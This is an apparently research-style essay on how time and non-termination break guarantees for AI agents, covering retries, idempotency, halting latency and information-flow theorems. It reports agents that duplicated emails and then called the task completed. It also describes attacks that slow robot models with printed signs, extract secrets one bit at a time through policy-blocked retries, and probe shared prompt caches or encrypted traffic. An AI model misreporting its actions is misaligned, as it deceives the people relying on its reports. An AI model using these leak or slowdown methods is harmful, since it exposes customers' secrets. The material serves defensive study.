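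In 1988, Craig Partridge described duplicate internet mail caused by timeouts. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent can't guarantee a mail is sent exactly once by looking in the Sent folder before retrying, however often it checks. The network may have lost the request, so that the mail will never go out, or only delayed it, so that the mail will go out later. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. To be certain of sending the mail when the request was lost, the agent must resend at some point. If the request was only delayed and the delay lasts beyond that point, the agent still resends, and the mail goes out twice.

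Li tested nine models on simulated services with injected faults, in 25,930 runs. The six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs when only the confirmation was lost, because they nearly always checked first, but in 56 percent when the original request was still on its way. These rates apply once a fault has happened and don't measure how often faults occur. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

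The ability to check whether an action had gone through sometimes did harm. Frontier models duplicated about 30 percent of the actions that they could look up but could not protect against repetition, compared with 13 percent of those they could not look up. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation.

The guarantee holds again if the delay has a known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a scaffold that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99 percent of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even waiting an hour got only 84 percent right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

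### Idempotent operations and their limits

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "handled" is idempotent, but sending an email is not. A service can make sending idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeats. If the client retries until it receives a confirmation, the operation therefore takes effect exactly once.

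In Li's experiments, offering keys on every action cut duplicates caused by delayed requests from 61 to 9 percent across four models. No retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

The proof for the support agent would therefore have to assume that the mail service keeps its promise about keys. Many services make no such promise, and ordinary internet mail has no such key. Others stop recognizing a key after a while, so they treat a very late retry as a new request. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, check whether a key has expired before a retry and claim no guarantee beyond what the provider declares.

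The client must also reuse the right key, and the choice is better not left to a model because a model can pick the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the extra key was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time.

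Agents make retries harder because a model asked to try again may reword the mail. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key partly from the request's content, so a reworded mail gets a new key and is sent as a second message. The scaffold should instead choose the key when the model first requests the mail, store the exact text with it, and resend that text without calling the model again.

If the service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the company has to choose between retrying, which could send the email twice, and not retrying, which could leave it unsent. For the support agent, it is probably better to send once, record the outcome as unknown and pass the ticket to a person.

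### What continues after the client stops waiting

A timeout limits how long the scaffold waits, but the provider's server may keep generating the reply until it detects the closed connection or reaches the output cap. Suppose the scaffold makes three attempts, and each times out after 10 seconds, when the model has generated 500 tokens. In the worst case, the provider generates and bills three full replies of 16,384 tokens, or 49,152 tokens in all, and the scaffold receives none of them.

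Khan notes that a provider may leave out the final usage report when a client cancels a streamed reply. A token counter that adds only reported usage would then undercount, so to enforce a spending limit, the scaffold has to count each abandoned call at its maximum possible cost.

A model's reply can also arrive after the scaffold has given up on the call. If the scaffold has already repeated the call and then processes both replies, it may carry out two tool requests instead of one. The scaffold should therefore number each attempt and discard replies to those it has abandoned. This works because a reply has no effect until the scaffold acts on it, but it can't undo a tool call that has already sent an email.

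### Checks that go out of date while the model works

Slow calls cause a different error even when they return in time. Suppose a search shows that an order has not shipped, the model takes 90 seconds to respond, and the agent then cancels the order. If the order ships during those 90 seconds, the agent has acted on an outdated result. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

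Longer deliberation makes it more likely. If an order's status changes at random once an hour on average, then

```
P(change within t seconds)  =  1 − e^(−t/3600)

t = 2:     0.06 percent
t = 90:    2.5 percent
```

An attacker who can both slow the model and change the record can deliberately make the change after the check and before the agent acts.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this flaw in 66 agent tasks that need at least two tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then changing it. They labelled 56 of the tasks as vulnerable. An automatic monitor that read only the tools' descriptions caught 14 percent of the agent's vulnerable plans. Rewriting the users' requests reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

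Their most effective remedy merged the check and the action into one tool, which shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds but did not close it. The model can no longer consider the result of the check before acting, so the remedy suits only steps that need no judgement in between. The same problem occurs on web pages, which can change between an agent's plan and its click. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents.

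A conditional operation, if the service offers one, removes the gap between the check and the action. The agent sends "cancel this order if it has still not shipped" instead of "cancel this order", and the order system performs the check and the cancellation as one step, so a slow model response can't make the check out of date.

A verifier can find such flaws by letting the outside world change during each call:

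```
havoc reply;  havoc w
```

Here w is the part of the world that the program shares with others. After this line, the proof can no longer use facts about w that the scaffold established before the call. If nobody ever changes some part of w, such as ticket numbers, the verifier can state that as an assumption and keep the facts about that part.

### Treating computation as instantaneous

Engineers of control systems have long written programs on the assumption that computation takes no time, and they have a method for justifying that assumption. It is called the synchronous hypothesis, and it underlies Esterel and Lustre, two programming languages that French researchers developed in the 1980s. A program runs in steps called ticks. At each tick it reads its inputs and produces its outputs at the same logical instant, so nothing outside the program can change in between. Proofs about such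 programs concern only the values at each tick, like value-only proofs about agents.

But the engineers check the hypothesis for each machine. They use worst-case execution time analysis to compute, from the compiled program and a model of the processor, a limit on how long the program can take to react to a tick. If the ticks are 10 milliseconds apart and the worst case is 6, every reaction ends before the next input. For a program that reads its inputs only once per tick, zero is then a safe approximation of the reaction time. The analysis requires known code, a limit on every loop and predictable hardware.

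An output cap limits how many times the loop can run. On a dedicated machine where no token takes more than 50 milliseconds, a reply of 16,384 tokens takes at most about 14 minutes, plus the time to read the prompt. This is over 270 times as long as a typical call of 3 seconds, and few applications can have ticks 14 minutes apart. A remote service lacks even this bound, because the caller does not control the network or the queue, and the provider may change the hardware at any time.

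Measurements cannot replace the analysis. Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a proven maximum, because most published slowdown attacks find inputs that take a long time to process, without showing that no other input takes longer.

### Logical execution time

Giotto, a language that Thomas Henzinger and colleagues developed at Berkeley around 2000, assigns each task a fixed logical execution time instead of a duration of zero. The task reads its inputs at the start of this period, and its outputs become visible exactly at the end, even if the computation finishes earlier. The program's visible timing is therefore the same on fast and slow machines if each task's worst-case execution time fits within its period.

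A remote model call cannot meet that condition either, but a scaffold can come close with its own clock. The scaffold sends the request, waits until the period D has passed, and then delivers the reply if it has one and `timeout` if not. To the rest of the program, every call takes D. The provider doesn't guarantee a reply within D, so the proof must cover a `timeout` on every call, but its statements about time depend only on the scaffold and its clock.

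| Model of a call | Duration | What must be true of the real call |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous hypothesis | Zero | It always finishes before the next tick |
| Logical execution time | D | It always finishes within D |
| Logical execution time with a timeout | D | Nothing, if the program can do without the reply |

The fixed duration makes fast calls slower. With D at 15 seconds, 20 calls take 5 minutes, even if each could have finished in 3 seconds, for a total of 1 minute. In return, a designer knows how old the model's information is. A reply that appears at time D depends on inputs from time 0. If the program uses that reply until the next one arrives at 2D, it relies on inputs that are up to 2D old. Holding back early replies also hides the model's working time from anyone who times the program.

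### A printed sign that slows a robot

In a vehicle or a robot, late replies can cause physical harm. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, studied models that recommend a driving action based on a road scene. The attacker places readable text in the camera's view, for example on a sign, which makes the model reason at length about a hypothetical situation. The attack counts as successful if it slows the model, whether or not the recommendation changes.

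In tests on 3,000 road images, four such texts slowed all three models by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. In a further test, a camera on a small stationary vehicle filmed a printed sign in an office, and the models took 2.03 to 4.74 times as long. Random text had almost no effect, and the texts that Kumar and colleagues used against text-only models barely slowed two of the three.

No robot was moving in these tests, so they show that the attack causes delays but not that it causes accidents. The absolute times are more worrying than the ratios. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds with random text in the scene and 47.7 seconds with the attacker's text. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 114 metres in the shorter time and 660 metres in the longer. Even the shorter time is far too long in an emergency, so a system that waited for this model to decide when to brake would be unsafe even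 without an attack.

Han and colleagues propose limiting time and tokens, and switching to a simpler policy when a limit is near. This policy is the program's response to `timeout`. An attacker can then trigger it by putting up a sign, so it has to be safe even if it is used often. Stopping is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

### How quickly a model can be halted

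Time limits also matter for mechanisms that stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during research, when it cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment. Monitoring prevents harm only if the company can act on an alarm in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

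Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether the job may continue. The delay comes from a cache that handles the large number of requests, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If the central service fails, the software denies all requests, unlike the Claude Code hook that lets a tool call proceed when its server is too slow to connect.

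The 35 seconds begin with the instruction to stop, so the full delay is

```
time to notice the problem  +  time to decide  +  at most 35 seconds
```

If the monitor is itself a language model, the first term includes a model call and needs its own time limit. An agent that makes a call every 3 seconds can make 11 more in 35 seconds, and each may start an action that halting the model does not undo. The harm an agent can still do after a decision to stop it therefore depends on what its tools can do in that time. For a job in an isolated test environment, 35 seconds is probably short enough, but if the agent can send mail or move money, the scaffold would also have to delay or limit those actions.

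## What noninterference theorems for agents leave out

Several agent systems come with a theorem that limits what secret or untrusted data can influence. The theorems for the three discussed here, LLMbda, FIDES and PerMIT, do not cover how long a run takes, and mostly do not cover whether it finishes. A call that never returns does not affect the proof about who receives data, but it can reveal a secret to someone waiting for a reply.

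### Comparing two runs

Noninterference means that secret inputs make no difference to what a given observer sees. The definition compares two runs with the same public input p and different secrets s and s′:

```
view(run(p, s))  =  view(run(p, s′))      for all p, s and s′
```

The function `view` defines what the observer can see. For the support agent, s could be the database's mark for suspected fraud, and p the customer's mail. If `view` returns only the text of the replies, marked and unmarked customers who send the same mail must get the same text, but not necessarily after the same delay.

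Most such theorems are termination-insensitive, which means that the views have to agree only if both runs finish. The following program has this weaker property:

```
if the customer is marked:  loop forever
send "We have received your message."
```

Marked customers never hear from the agent, so they can work out that they are marked. The noninterference property still holds because all runs that finish send the same text. The usual defence is that a run can reveal only one bit this way, namely whether it finished.

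Askarov, Hunt and colleagues explain in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that termination-insensitive noninterference is popular because it accepts more programs than the stronger, termination-sensitive version. The stronger version requires either a difficult proof that secrets never affect whether the program finishes, or a ban on loops that depend on secrets. For an agent, the proof would have to show that a remote model always returns when its prompt contains a secret. The ban would stop the agent from looping over confidential search results.

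Systems that check information flow while a program runs enforce a policy by stopping the program, and whether they stop it can depend on secret data. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program asks a model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model, in the same conversation, to set x to true. Last, it asks for x. The LLMbda interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the message that would change x, because the conversation would otherwise contain information about the secret. But the program tries to send that message only if the secret is true, so stopping it reveals the secret.

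### Outputs before a program hangs

The one-bit defence fails if the program produces output along the way. Askarov and colleagues give an example of this kind:

```
for i = 0, 1, 2, …, max:
    output i
    if i = secret:  loop forever
```

A program can leak a secret number by counting upward, outputting each number, and entering an endless inner loop when it reaches the secret. The last number it outputs is the secret. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, three established tools for checking information flow, accept such programs. The outer loop does not depend on the secret, and the inner loop does not output or assign anything, so the program follows the tools' rules.

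In a test on a 3 GHz machine, a program of this kind leaked a 32-bit secret in under 6 seconds. A separate process decided that the program had hung when its latest output stopped changing, which is in effect a timeout. The program can leak the secret just as well by crashing instead of looping forever.

Askarov and colleagues also prove that an attacker who watches a single run can do no better than this brute-force search. In a deterministic program with the weaker property, every secret produces the same sequence of public outputs, except that the sequence may stop at a different point. After watching for up to t outputs, an attacker has seen one of at most t + 1 things: the sequence stopped after 0, 1, …, t − 1 outputs, or it reached output t. A secret of N bits has 2^N possible values, so

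```
to learn the secret with certainty:                t  ≥  2^N − 1
gain over a blind guess, if all values
are equally likely:                                at most  t / 2^N
```

This protects a random 128-bit key, since even a billion outputs raise the chance of guessing it by only about 3 in 10^30. At the rate in the test, finding a credit card number with about 50 unknown bits would take about 18 and a half days. But many of the secrets an agent handles are much smaller. Finding a four-digit PIN takes at most 9,999 outputs, and finding a fraud mark takes one.

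### The LLMbda theorem

An agent is not deterministic, so its secrets can affect the probabilities of its results. Garby and colleagues therefore describe a program by a subdistribution μ, which gives the probability μ(q) that a run finishes with the observable result q. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the run does not finish, called its divergence:

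```
div(μ)  =  1 − Σ μ(q)
```

Suppose the support agent asks a model to choose between two standard replies, A and B. If the customer is marked and the choice is B, the agent first does an extra check, which hangs in 80 percent of these cases:

| Customer | Reply A | Reply B | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marked | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The extra check sends nothing, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept this program. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the probabilities given that a run finishes, but found this definition incorrect. One problem is that it would reject this program, because the table shows that among runs that finish, unmarked customers get reply A half the time and marked customers get it five times in six.

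Their final definition requires the two subdistributions to be compatible. This means that a third subdistribution ω is at least as large as both everywhere:

```
μ(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  ν(q) ≤ ω(q)  for every q,    with  Σ ω(q) ≤ 1
```

One could make the two programs behave identically just by letting each finish more often. In the table, the row for unmarked customers can serve as ω.

The main theorem states that, for every LLMbda program, if two starting points differ only in data that the observer is not allowed to see, their observable results are compatible. This covers agents that generate code and run it. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected when an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, even if the program relabels untrusted data as trusted.

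The proof uses an altered version of the language that replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as the computation depends on something the observer isn't allowed to see. The altered program finishes at least as often as the original and behaves the same for both secrets, so its results can serve as ω. The proof therefore removes the computations whose running time could depend on the secret.

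For programs that always finish, compatible results are equal. For other programs, the divergence limits how much the results can differ. Since μ and ν both lie below ω, each difference |μ(q) − ν(q)| is at most (ω(q) − μ(q)) + (ω(q) − ν(q)). Adding these up over all results, and halving the sum, gives the bound that Garby and colleagues prove:

```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|   ≤   (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2
```

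The left side is the statistical distance between the results. For the two kinds of customer, it is ½ × (0 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the bound is also (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2.

This distance ignores the last column of the table. An observer who notices timeouts can treat "no reply" as another result, which raises the distance to ½ × (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. If half of all customers are marked, an observer who flips a coin whenever no reply comes guesses correctly 60 percent of the time, while one who takes a missing reply as a sign of a mark guesses correctly 70 percent of the time. In general, an observer who sees timeouts can gain up to the larger of the two divergences instead of their average.

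Divergence includes every run that the interpreter stops for violating a policy. The interpreter reports such a stop as an error, so an observer who can read its error messages need not wait for a timeout. Stops may be common under strict policies. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL, the earlier system in which a model writes a program for each task, on 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. They do not report a divergence for either system, so the size of the bound in practice is unknown.

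The theorem also compares only final results. Tools in its model change a simulated world inside the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. If a real agent sends three emails and then hangs, its run counts as missing probability, and the theorem does not constrain those emails. The agent's checks would probably still stop an email that contained a secret, because LLMbda tools can test the labels of their arguments when the agent calls them. But the number of emails sent before the agent hangs could reveal a secret in the same way as the counting program.

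Even a program that always finishes can leak information through its running time, as in the earlier example where an extra model call delays the reply to marked customers. If that call takes place in a separate conversation labelled secret and every call returns, both divergences are 0, so the bound on the leak is also 0, even though the delay reveals which customers are marked.

### A retry loop around the monitor

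A leak of one bit per run matters more when someone can repeat the run. CaMeL tracks information flow inside its own interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed attempts. Garby and colleagues point out that this loop learns whether the policy blocked each attempt, and that nothing tracks this information. An adaptive program could use it as follows:

```
for each bit of the secret:
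    run a program that the policy blocks only if this bit is 1
    record whether the policy blocked it
```

Each run reveals only one bit, which a termination-insensitive guarantee allows, but repeated runs together reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues describe the leak as a design flaw and do not report an attack that uses it. Limiting retries would help, since five attempts, each with two possible outcomes, reveal at most five bits, though that is still more than enough to reveal a fraud mark.

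Repeated runs also reveal a secret much faster than brute-force counting within a single run. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld tested a program that Jif accepts and that either hangs or finishes depending on one chosen bit of a secret. They extracted about one bit per second, so a card number would take less than a minute instead of 18 and a half days. The time grows in proportion to the number of bits, whereas with counting it doubles with each additional bit.

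Garby and colleagues avoid CaMeL's problem by moving the retries into a practice phase. Their agent writes and repairs its program using artificial data, so a failure there reveals nothing about the real secrets. It then runs the finished program once on the real data, and a policy violation ends that run. The agent itself therefore never retries on real data, but a company could bring retries back by automatically resubmitting failed tickets, and a customer can do the same by opening ticket after ticket.

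Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose a restriction that limits the leak to one bit over any number of runs, apart from anything the policy deliberately releases. Secret data and data from the attacker may each affect whether a program finishes, but not in combination, so the attacker cannot choose which bit to test next.

This rule would be hard for an agent to satisfy. The support agent puts the customer's text and confidential database rows into the same prompt, so both can influence whether the model requests a forbidden action or keeps the loop running. To satisfy it, the company would have to keep the two in separate conversations and prevent them from jointly determining when the run ends.

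### What FIDES and PerMIT assume

Even leaving timing aside, the FIDES theorem guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a property that stops a program from copying confidential data into a public place but lets the data influence what the program does next. For example, an agent might use a confidential record to decide which of two public leaflets to send a customer. Neither leaflet contains confidential text, so explicit secrecy holds, but the customer may be able to infer what the record says. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive because it would essentially forbid public actions after the agent has read anything confidential.

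They also assume that adversaries may see tool calls and their effects but do not directly observe the queries to the language model or its responses. They explicitly exclude timing and the length of network packets. The theorem therefore does not cover someone who watches the encrypted traffic between the agent and the provider but cannot read it.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses noninterference for a different purpose, to protect an agent's long-term memory from planted text. The untrusted text takes the place of the secret, and it must not influence the agent's behaviour. One model plans and calls tools, while another reads the untrusted memory and passes on only opaque references. The planning model can read untrusted text only after a user or a verifier model has confirmed it on a display.

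Their theorem on reasoning compares two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and different untrusted text. If the displays and the decisions made at them also match, the agent behaves identically in both runs. Lean has checked this result for the single-user version.

Jiang and colleagues describe the property as termination-insensitive and compare runs only after the same number of interpreter steps. These steps have no duration, so a tool call counts as part of one step whether it takes a millisecond or an hour.

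The theorems also assume that the memory store is unlimited. In a real system, an error message about a full store would give the agent information about the amount of untrusted text, and an attacker can control that amount. The theorems therefore require a system with limited storage to delete untrusted entries silently. This preserves the theorems, but an attacker who floods the store may be able to push out useful entries.

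The design also handles some other resource failures. If the reading model crashes or exhausts its budget, the planning model receives the same kind of reference as after a successful search. If the planning model later tries to use a reference that has no value, it gets an ordinary rejection, and only the display shows that no value was found.

The theorem does not cover a time limit on the whole session, because the limit can leave the two runs with different numbers of steps. Suppose a company ends every session after five minutes, and planted text keeps the reading model running for ten. The attacker has then prevented all of the agent's later actions without changing anything on the display.

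### What a deployment still has to establish

These exclusions are legitimate. Every security theorem has to specify an observer, and readers can check a stated assumption. The theorems also address the more damaging leaks, since an email containing a whole mailbox usually does far more harm than a delay that reveals one bit. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. If a theorem also required identical timing, hardly any agent that puts secrets into a prompt would satisfy it, because the length of a model's reasoning depends on the prompt.

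But a channel that a theorem leaves out can still leak information. Svenningsson and Sands recount that Butler Lampson coined the term "covert channel", for channels not intended for communication, over 30 years before their 2009 paper. Many of the security researchers who followed considered such channels not worth the effort. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the running time of cryptographic operations can reveal secret keys, and later researchers carried out such an attack over a network, against a library that web servers commonly used.

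A company that relies on one of the agent theorems therefore has to show that its assumptions hold in the deployed system:

| Theorem | Assumption | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Adversaries do not see model queries or responses | Nobody can infer them from the size or timing of network traffic |
| LLMbda | It does not matter what an observer learns from unfinished runs | Such runs are rare or reveal little, and nobody can repeat them freely |
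| PerMIT | The store is unlimited and steps have no duration | Storage and time limits do not let untrusted text change what the agent does |

Encryption alone does not meet the requirement for FIDES, because it hides the content of messages but not when the agent sends them, and usually not their approximate length.

If the company can't close a channel completely, it can state what the channel may reveal. Svenningsson and Sands do this with a second, small program D that computes the permitted information. Leaving out public inputs, their condition for two secrets s and s′ is

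```
the public results are the same for s and s′,  and
if  D(s) = D(s′),  then  transcript(s) = transcript(s′)
```

where the transcript records what an attacker can observe through the side channel. For the support agent, D could return the number of orders a customer has placed. Customers with the same number of orders would then have to produce identical transcripts, whether or not they are marked for fraud. The extra model call for marked customers would violate this condition if the transcript included the time.

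The paper considers only programs that always finish, and its transcript consists of the program's branch decisions. Branch decisions are a reasonable substitute for running time in a short cryptographic routine. They work less well for an agent, because two runs with the same branches can take very different amounts of time if the model generates more hidden reasoning in one of them. An agent's transcript would therefore also have to include the length and duration of each model call.

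## What length and timing reveal in practice

Since 2024, researchers have used the length and timing of model calls to recognise the topic of encrypted conversations and to learn what other customers of a service had recently asked. These attacks don't require a flaw in the encryption or any influence over the model.

### Who can see what

A single call gives off several signals, and not everyone can see all of them:

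| Signal | What it depends on | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | Length of the tokens in each packet | Anyone on the network path |
| Gaps between packets | How quickly the model generates each token | Anyone on the network path |
| Time to first token | Length of the prompt, server load, and how much of the prompt is in a cache | The caller and anyone on the path |
| Total length and duration | Number of tokens generated | The caller, anyone on the path, and sometimes another user of the same machine |
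| Usage report and bill | Exact counts of input, output and cached tokens | The account holder |

The network path includes the internet provider and anyone on the same Wi-Fi network. The support agent's customers are not on the path between the company and its model provider, so they see only the emails, the length of those emails and how long the agent took to answer. But if the model provider reuses work from one customer for another, a customer may learn about others from how long its own requests take and how much they cost.

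### The attacks of 2024

Providers usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, hides the text but preserves its size almost exactly:

```
size of the encrypted message  =  size of the text  +  a constant
```

If each token is sent separately, an eavesdropper can work out the tokens' lengths from encrypted traffic. For "Your parcel left today.", the lengths are 4, 7, 5, 6 and 1 characters, counting spaces. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from such sequences. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents in company networks, reports that they reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

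Another attack from that year needs only the total time of a call. Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie observed that the number of output tokens can depend on something private, such as the target language of a translation. Generation time is roughly proportional to that number, so the call's duration can reveal the language.

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr exploited speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This makes predictable text arrive faster than surprising text. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), such techniques improve average speed but make timing depend on the data. A provider that generated every token at the same pace would avoid this leak but lose the speed gain.

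### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

Sending several tokens in one packet hides their individual lengths. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper can still recognise a conversation's topic, in this case the legality of money laundering. The researchers sent 100 phrasings of the question, 100 times each, to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated Quora questions. They added spaces at random places in every copy so that the providers' caches would not affect the timing. They recorded the size of each encrypted record in the streamed replies and the time until the next one.

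They trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: a set of decision trees (LightGBM), a recurrent neural network (LSTM) and a small pretrained language model (DistilBERT), which received the sizes and gaps as if they were words. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings from training to use in the test.

Each score is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives this threshold as 98 percent, but only 12 models exceed that in its table.

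Most of the useful information came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, a classifier scored 100 percent using sizes alone and at most 64.3 percent using only the time gaps between packets. Scores were 81.9 to 84.0 percent for Google's Gemini models and 71.2 to 77.5 percent for Amazon's Nova models.

In these data nearly half the conversations were on the topic, which makes the task much easier than searching for something rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also projected the precision for an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic:

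```
precision  =  R / (R + 10,000 × F)      R = recall,  F = false-alarm rate
```

For 17 models the projected precision was 100 percent at a recall of 5 to 20 percent, and for 8 of them it was still 100 percent at a recall of 50 percent. These figures are much less certain than they look, because the test set probably had only about 2,343 unrelated conversations. That is a fifth of the unrelated questions, and for four other models precision at 50 percent recall was 10.5 percent, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in 2,343 conversations. With no false alarms in a test set of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms for every real conversation in the traffic, and precision at 50 percent recall would be under 4 percent.

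The attack is more dangerous when the eavesdropper already suspects someone. If one in ten of that person's conversations is on the topic, the same pessimistic false-alarm rate gives a precision of about 98 percent. McDonald and Bar Or ask readers to interpret the projections conservatively, but they found that the attack on one model kept improving with more training data. They also did not test longer conversations, which might reveal more.

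### How providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. According to Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI added a field of random text of random length to each streamed response, and Microsoft's Azure service later copied this fix. Mistral added a parameter with a similar effect.

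The researchers measured three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each message |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, despite a score of 92.9 percent. A high score can go with poor precision when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the Azure version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 percent, but its projected precision was only 2.3 percent at a recall of 10 percent. Microsoft's assessment is therefore plausible for mass surveillance, but less so for a small group of suspects.

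Grouping tokens worked less consistently. In simulations, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's models, which already sent an estimated 4.4 tokens at a time, scored 99 percent.

The support agent can avoid much of this by turning streaming off, because nobody watches its replies appear. An eavesdropper then sees only one size and one duration per call, but the pattern of calls can still reveal information. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of small teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier using packet sizes, directions and times identified the kind of task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. Tasks remained recognisable when the observer saw only one agent's traffic.

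In single conversations, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 97.7 percent for identifying which of ten models was answering and 76.7 percent for identifying which of six categories the prompt belonged to. All the models ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a list it had trained on. An eavesdropper on the open internet would face more models, more tasks and more noise. Even so, a company that relies on the FIDES theorem can't assume that an ordinary connection hides its model calls.

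### What a fast first token reveals

Prompt caching makes repeated input cheaper and shortens the time to the first token. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token for a prompt the server had not seen, and 32.8 milliseconds when a 2,119-token prefix was cached. A customer who shares a cache with others can use this difference to test what they have sent.

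Suppose the support agent's prompts start with fixed instructions followed by an eight-digit customer number. An attacker who knows the instructions sends them with a guessed number and times the first token. A fast reply means someone recently sent that number. If the attacker repeats a guess, the reply may be fast only because the first attempt put the number in the cache.

The attacker recovers unknown text by guessing a continuation, extending the prompt when a reply comes back fast, and repeating. Many servers make this harder by caching in blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess speeds up the reply only if the whole block is right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^83 possible blocks. Addagada points out that this protects free text but not form fields. An eight-digit field has only 10^8 possible values, and checking whether a particular customer contacted the company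 takes a single request.

According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal depends on the length of the prefix, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran an attack that recovers the next token of a hidden prompt, which succeeded for 92.4 percent of targets on a model with 14 billion parameters but only 6.2 percent on one with 1.8 billion, because a small model processes even an uncached prompt quickly.

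### Audits of shared caches

Large providers generally keep each organisation's cache separate. But many companies reach these providers through a gateway, a service that accepts requests for many models and forwards them. If the gateway sends everyone's requests under its own credentials, the provider treats the companies as one customer and they share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested for cache sharing between accounts in late 2025, using the gateway OpenRouter and three providers, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. A simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. The test found no sign of sharing when the accounts called the providers directly. Through OpenRouter's default credentials, all three providers shared caches across accounts, though the rate at OpenAI was only 4.8 percent. The sharing stopped when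 each account supplied its own provider key.

Timing revealed the cache sharing only at Fireworks. At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence was the number of cached tokens in the usage report, which gateways pass on so customers can check their bills. This number is a better signal than time because network noise does not affect it.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, built a test from this count. Two accounts, A and B, send a long random prompt P and an unrelated prompt P′ in a fixed order:

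```
A sends P      0 cached tokens        nobody has sent P before
B sends P      1,408 cached tokens    B reads what A stored
A sends P      1,408 cached tokens    the cache still holds P
B sends P′     0 cached tokens        unrelated text is not cached
```

The third request shows the cache was working, so a zero for the second request would mean the accounts are separate. All five open-source gateways that Sun and colleagues ran with a shared credential gave the pattern above with OpenAI and a similar one with Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they found sharing for 12 of 28 popular model labels. They found none for one label on the route they tested, got inconclusive results for 11, and didn't test the other 4.

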